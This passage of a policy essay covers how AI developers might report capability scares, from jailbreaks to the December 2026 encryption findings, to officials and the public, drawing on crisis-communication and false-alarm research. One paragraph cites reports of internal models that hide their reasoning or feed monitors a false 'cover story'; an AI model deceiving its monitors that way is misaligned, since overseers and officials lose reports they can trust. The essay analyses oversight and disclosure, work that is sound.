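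Stan reports that six companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31. These auditors could serve as on-call evaluators if their contracts require them to answer at night and let them speak to officials without the company's permission. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that most jailbreak-reporting programmes have confidentiality terms that prevent researchers from ever telling governments what they found. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no such terms. An evaluator paid by the developer also wants to keep the client. Kolt and colleagues suggest that independent auditors approved by regulators could help detect misreporting.

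The first-hour brief already includes the dissenting view of the tester who put the chance of a substantial gain at 30%. The developer could also give officials the phone number of a safety engineer who is allowed to speak to them without a manager on the line.

A developer may have plenty of internal dissent to record. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees doubted the two companies could safely release their strongest models. Some feared that executives would put profit first. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no figure for "many", so officials can't tell how common the doubts are. But they can reasonably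 infer that a company's agreed position may omit some of its researchers' views.

Mills's sources described advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or give monitors a false "cover story". A developer that trusted such a model's explanation could unintentionally mislead officials.

An official can check a developer's past statements in a minute, although the record takes years to build. The record is useful only if the statements were specific. Suppose a developer has told officials ten times that there was a 10% chance of a real hazard, and four of the hazards turned out to be real. If its estimates had been sound, four or more would have been real only about 1% of the time. If none had been real, that would be weaker evidence that the estimates were sound, because even with a true chance of 20% each time, all ten would have been harmless about 11% of the time.

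### Protecting reports without protecting negligence

Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $20 million, and the developer thinks calling officials has a 30% chance of causing one. The expected cost of calling is then $6 million. If a concealed finding had a 50% chance of coming to light, calling would be cheaper only if discovery cost the company more than $12 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the company's main financial reason to call would be fear of lawsuits and lost customers.

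Legal protection makes it less risky for a developer to call officials. Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would shield a company from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. They would also let developers share a dangerous finding with only some agencies, and would remove the company's name from reports that go to competitors. Under a voluntary scheme, developers might pay a deposit and get it back gradually for reporting in good faith.

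The objection is that such rules reward carelessness. A company could ignore a known flaw for months, report it the day before an attack and claim protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a dispute over SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI testified for it in April 2026 and later withdrew its support. An Anthropic spokesperson called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

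That criticism is fair when a law excuses the harm itself, but a law can protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes. Since the 1970s, American pilots have sent accounts of their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator does not use them to punish the sender unless they concern an accident or a crime. Under a similar rule for AI, a court could not treat the 14:05 alert as an admission, but it could still use the logs, emails and test results that existed anyway. The protection would lapse if the developer knew its statement was false. Kolt and colleagues also want penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

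Even a narrow rule may make it harder for a victim to learn what the developer knew. No protection can remove the developer's greatest fear, that the model will be withdrawn, because officials would still need to be free to withdraw it and to warn anyone in danger.

Officials can instead make concealment riskier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want confidentiality agreements to let researchers notify governments. If that raised the chance of discovery from 50% to 90%, calling officials would be cheaper than concealment if discovery cost the company more than about $6.7 million, a little over half the earlier figure.

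## What should the public be told, and how is a false alarm withdrawn?

A developer that briefs officials privately at 15:00 may have to explain itself to the public minutes later. In the 14:00 example, the stricter filter comes on at 15:10 and blocks about 4% of harmless coding requests. If 100,000 people each make ten such requests in the next hour, they will get about 40,000 refusals, and some of them will complain online. Staff at the partner clouds and the outside firm also know that something is wrong. The developer therefore needs to have a public statement ready when it briefs officials.

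The developer should publish the statement once users lose something, outsiders need to protect themselves, or the story starts to spread. Until then it can wait, because announcing a jailbreak before fixing it encourages more people to look for it, and a scare that no outsider has noticed may be over by the evening.

It also needs a way to withdraw a warning. With the 2.5% threshold from the earlier hypothetical case, officials would issue a warning even when a hazard is only 5% likely. Of such warnings, 19 in 20 would be false, so officials would usually have to withdraw them.

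### What crisis-communication research supports

The usual advice is that a first statement should say what the organisation knows, what it does not know, what it is doing and when it will next report. *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication*, a manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives similar advice. Promising a time for the next report gives reporters a reason to wait instead of guessing. The advice comes largely from practitioners' experience, but researchers have tested parts of it.

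Researchers call it stealing thunder when an organisation breaks its own bad news before somebody else does. In an experiment by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), people rated an organisation as more credible, and its crisis as less severe, when it disclosed the crisis itself than when another party did. Claeys and Cauberghe (2012) found that a company that disclosed first could protect its reputation with plain facts, while one that let others break the news did better if it also apologised. Arpan and Pompper (2003) tested the tactic on journalists and found that it made the spokesperson more credible but also made the journalists keener to pursue the story.

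These experiments compare a company that speaks first with one that somebody else exposes. In a capability scare, there is a third possibility, that the report may prove false before the public hears of it. Making a crisis seem less severe also helps the company but harms the public if the danger is serious. The research supports speaking first when the news will come out anyway, but provides little evidence on whether to announce every unconfirmed report.

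Admitting uncertainty may reduce public trust less than companies often fear. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. This matches the advice on wording for officials, but the participants were reading routine statistics, and people wondering whether their bank is safe are less calm.

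Confident early statements can reduce public trust if later information contradicts them. Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans about projections of COVID-19 deaths. Playing down uncertainty could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but later reversals could weaken that gain or even reduce trust. In a study by Batteux and colleagues (2022), 328 British adults read a vaccine announcement and then information that conflicted with it. Those who had read a confident announcement lost more trust than those who had read an uncertain one.

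Sounding confident can help a developer until events contradict what it said. A developer speaking an hour into a scare has a good chance of being contradicted the same day, so it should accept the small early disadvantage of admitting what it doesn't know.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for other influences on casualties, they found that a one-standard-deviation rise in an area's false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings with no tornado) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

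Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different conclusion based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents took shelter. Residents had little idea what the ratio was and overestimated the accuracy of warnings. An earlier survey by Trainor and colleagues (2015) also found that people misjudged the ratio, but that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act.

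The survey studies depend on people accurately remembering or predicting their own behaviour, while casualty figures show what happened but not why. Areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not measure.

In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Treatment cost money, and an untreated road that froze brought a large penalty. When the computer's advice produced more false alarms, people followed it less and made worse decisions. A slightly lower false-alarm rate made no significant difference, but adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved compliance and decisions.

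False alarms probably do some damage, though less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. A developer should not hold back a justified warning for fear of a false alarm. It should give the odds, because people who hear "a 5% chance" have less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. AI scares are rarer than tornado warnings, come from rival companies instead of one agency, and concern unfamiliar dangers that most people cannot see. One company's false alarm might also make people doubt another company's warning, an effect that none of these studies could detect.

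### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07am on January 13, 2018, phones and televisions across Hawaii carried a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The warning ended "This is not a drill." A state warning officer had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the officer did not hear or understand the instructions identifying the exercise as a test. The recorded exercise message included the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill."

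US Pacific Command, which is responsible for telling the state about real missiles, quickly verified that there was none. According to the timeline in MPR News (2018), the state's emergency agency told Governor David Ige at 8:09 that the alert was false, but did not post the news on Twitter and Facebook until 8:20. Ige repeated it at 8:24, after a delay that he blamed on not knowing his Twitter password. The correction did not reach phones through the alert system until 8:45.

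The agency learned of its mistake after two minutes but took another 36 to correct it properly. It had stopped sending the alert early on, but this didn't help people who had already received it. Nobody had prepared a correction, so staff had to work out which type of emergency message to use, ask federal officials about it, and write the text. Nicole McGinnis, an official at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and phone networks, told senators that the delay had worsened the panic (McGinnis (2018), *Hawaii False Missile Alert*).

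The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* blamed the false missile alert on human error and inadequate safeguards. The FCC concluded that reasonable precautions would have prevented both the alert and the delay in correcting it, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. The FCC recommended that agencies have two authorised people check such alerts before sending them, separate test systems from live ones, and write procedures for correcting false alerts. It also told them to stop saying "This is not a drill" in drills, as WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reports.

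An AI developer can make it a rule to write the retraction, and decide who may send it, before sending a warning. The draft needs blanks only for the facts that will change. The retraction should go out through every channel that carried the warning, because a social media post may not reach a customer who was warned by email. The person authorised to send it needs a deputy, and both need working passwords for those channels.

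Withdrawing a warning too quickly could mean dismissing a real threat. The developer could let its duty officer announce alone that a warning is in doubt, but require a second person, such as the head of testing, to agree before withdrawing it. Both should know in advance what evidence they need. In the 14:00 example, they might need evidence that a rival model also breaks every target Model M broke, and the names of the owners of all three accounts.

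A developer cannot retract a government's warning, so an agency that has issued one needs its own draft retraction and a named person to send it. Officials should also see the developer's retraction before it goes out, in case it reveals a secret, but they should have only perhaps 15 minutes to object. Otherwise a false alarm could stand for hours while somebody looks for an official to approve the correction.

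### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

The encryption findings that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on December 5 show how hard it is to inform the public about a danger without describing it. The public learned of the findings in stages. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that after the companies told the US government, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

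| Date | Who spoke | What they disclosed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic | A theoretical attack on newer, quantum-era encryption | – |
| December 2 | NSA alone | AI companies' discoveries pose a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information | Which systems, whose discoveries, and any link to Anthropic's paper |
| December 2 | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | No "immediate and widespread threat" | The same |
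| December 3 | NCSC | The discovery is new and valid, affects algorithms in use, and is separate from Anthropic's paper | Which algorithms, and whether the threat involves quantum computers |
| December 3 | NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards | Continued confidence in its quantum-era standards | The undisclosed findings |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | They found the weaknesses separately, in the underlying mathematics | Which algorithms, the methods and the exact dates |

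Reuters could not reconcile the two American statements of December 2, and the agencies did not return its messages, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The statements may well be compatible. The NSA was addressing the owners of national security systems, whose information may have to stay secret for decades and whose enemies include other states. An enemy can record encrypted messages now and read them once it has a way to break the encryption. That is a serious threat to a spy agency, even if bank accounts are in no immediate danger. One sentence explaining this on the day would have removed the apparent contradiction.

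Investors sold without waiting for one. Bitcoin fell almost 14% at one point on December 3 before recovering some of the loss (The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026)). It fell 29% from its peak of $61,243 on December 1 to its low of $43,303 on December 5. Cryptocurrencies as a whole lost $203 billion in the last 24 hours of that slide (Berkowitz's *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026)). More than 500,000 traders, many of whom had borrowed to invest, had to sell. Forced sales push prices down further, so the fall is a poor measure of how dangerous investors thought the findings were.

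The companies' reassurance, "not an immediate threat to the public," hardly helped. Bitcoin rose about 3% after the joint statement but lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, and the companies had not disclosed whether their findings affected it, so owners still did not know whether their bitcoin was at risk.

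### What secrecy protected and what it left to guesswork

Withholding the methods was clearly right, because replacing encryption takes years and a published attack would have helped criminals and foreign governments long before most organisations could switch. An attacker who knew only the name of a weak algorithm would still know where to search, which matters more now that AI can do much of the searching.

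But the name was only partly secret. On December 2 the NSA also published a list of encryption methods to remove from sensitive networks, including some in wide use on websites, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The agency had to tell defenders what to replace, and everyone else could read the list. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects the guesses that followed:

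- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
- The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word that cryptographers use more loosely than most people do.
- Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, another common method, were affected.
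- Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

A foreign intelligence agency could draw the same inferences as Valsorda, so withholding the name probably protected less each day. It still left attackers unsure which guess was right, but defenders were equally unsure and could not tell which systems to fix first. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that costs more than a planned one and takes important systems offline. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes online fears that banks were days or weeks from exposure.

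Some of the confusion could have been avoided without revealing any secrets. Anthropic could have made clear on December 2 that the government's warning did not concern its published paper, but the companies confirmed this only three days later, after the British had already done so. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, also told people what the news meant for them, without saying anything that would help an attacker. He said that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, that people should not worry about their bank accounts, and that devices with automatic updates would get the stronger encryption without their owners doing anything.

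Publishing the exact discovery dates might help a rival state estimate how capable a model must be to find such flaws, but withholding them also shields the companies from questions about how promptly they reported. An independent reviewer with access to the dates could answer those questions without making the dates public.

Before drafting a public statement, a developer should consider who could use each detail. A prompt or the name of an unrepaired flaw could help attackers, while customers could use the time when service will return. If a detail could help both attackers and defenders, such as the name of a weak algorithm, the developer should tell defenders privately first and plan for it to become public soon.

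### Public statements for the 14:00 report

At 15:10, when the filter comes on, the developer in the example posts a short notice that it is checking a report that a way around Model M's safeguards could help attackers, that a new filter may refuse some harmless coding requests, and that the next update will come at 15:45. The developer has already drafted two versions of that update, each of which assumes further findings invented for the example.

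If the team has found that one of the three accounts belongs to an attacker, it publishes this:

> **Model M: report confirmed, 15:45.** Somebody has got around Model M's safeguards and used it to write software attacks. We have closed their account and warned the organisation they targeted. We do not yet know whether anyone else has done the same. Since 15:40, only verified organisations have been able to use Model M. Other customers can use our older model in the meantime. We ask anyone who runs computer systems to install any outstanding security updates today. We have told the government what we know. We will post another update here at 17:00, even if we have nothing new to report.

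If the rival has matched Model M on every target and all three accounts belong to testers, it publishes this instead:

> **Warning about Model M withdrawn at 15:45.** At 15:10 we said we were checking whether a way around Model M's safeguards could help attackers. We have found no sign that it gives them anything new. Another company's public model broke every test program that ours did. The way around our safeguards is real, and we are still working to block it. We suspended three accounts that turned out to belong to security testers and have restored them. We are still checking some past use of the model. We have switched off the filter that refused some coding requests, and we are sorry for the disruption. We will publish a fuller account by noon tomorrow.

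The second statement withdraws only the warning. A developer in a hurry might mistakenly write that the report was false, when the jailbreak worked and the outside firm could prove it within minutes. The team is also still searching its traffic, so it cannot claim that nobody misused the model.

The withdrawal explains what happened because a bare denial leaves people with nothing to replace their first belief. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), participants read that a warehouse fire had started near a closet full of paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still blamed the paint and gas, but fewer did so when the text offered another cause, arson. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies of such corrections and found that they greatly reduce the influence of a false claim, though a small effect remains.

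Neither statement includes the 12-out-of-20 score or the probabilities from the private brief. Officials need these figures to decide whether to close the model, but a customer reading "60%" on a phone could easily mistake it for the chance of being attacked. The developer can include the figures in the next day's account, where there is room to explain them. If reporters get the brief before then, the developer should publish the figures at once, together with the rival model's score.
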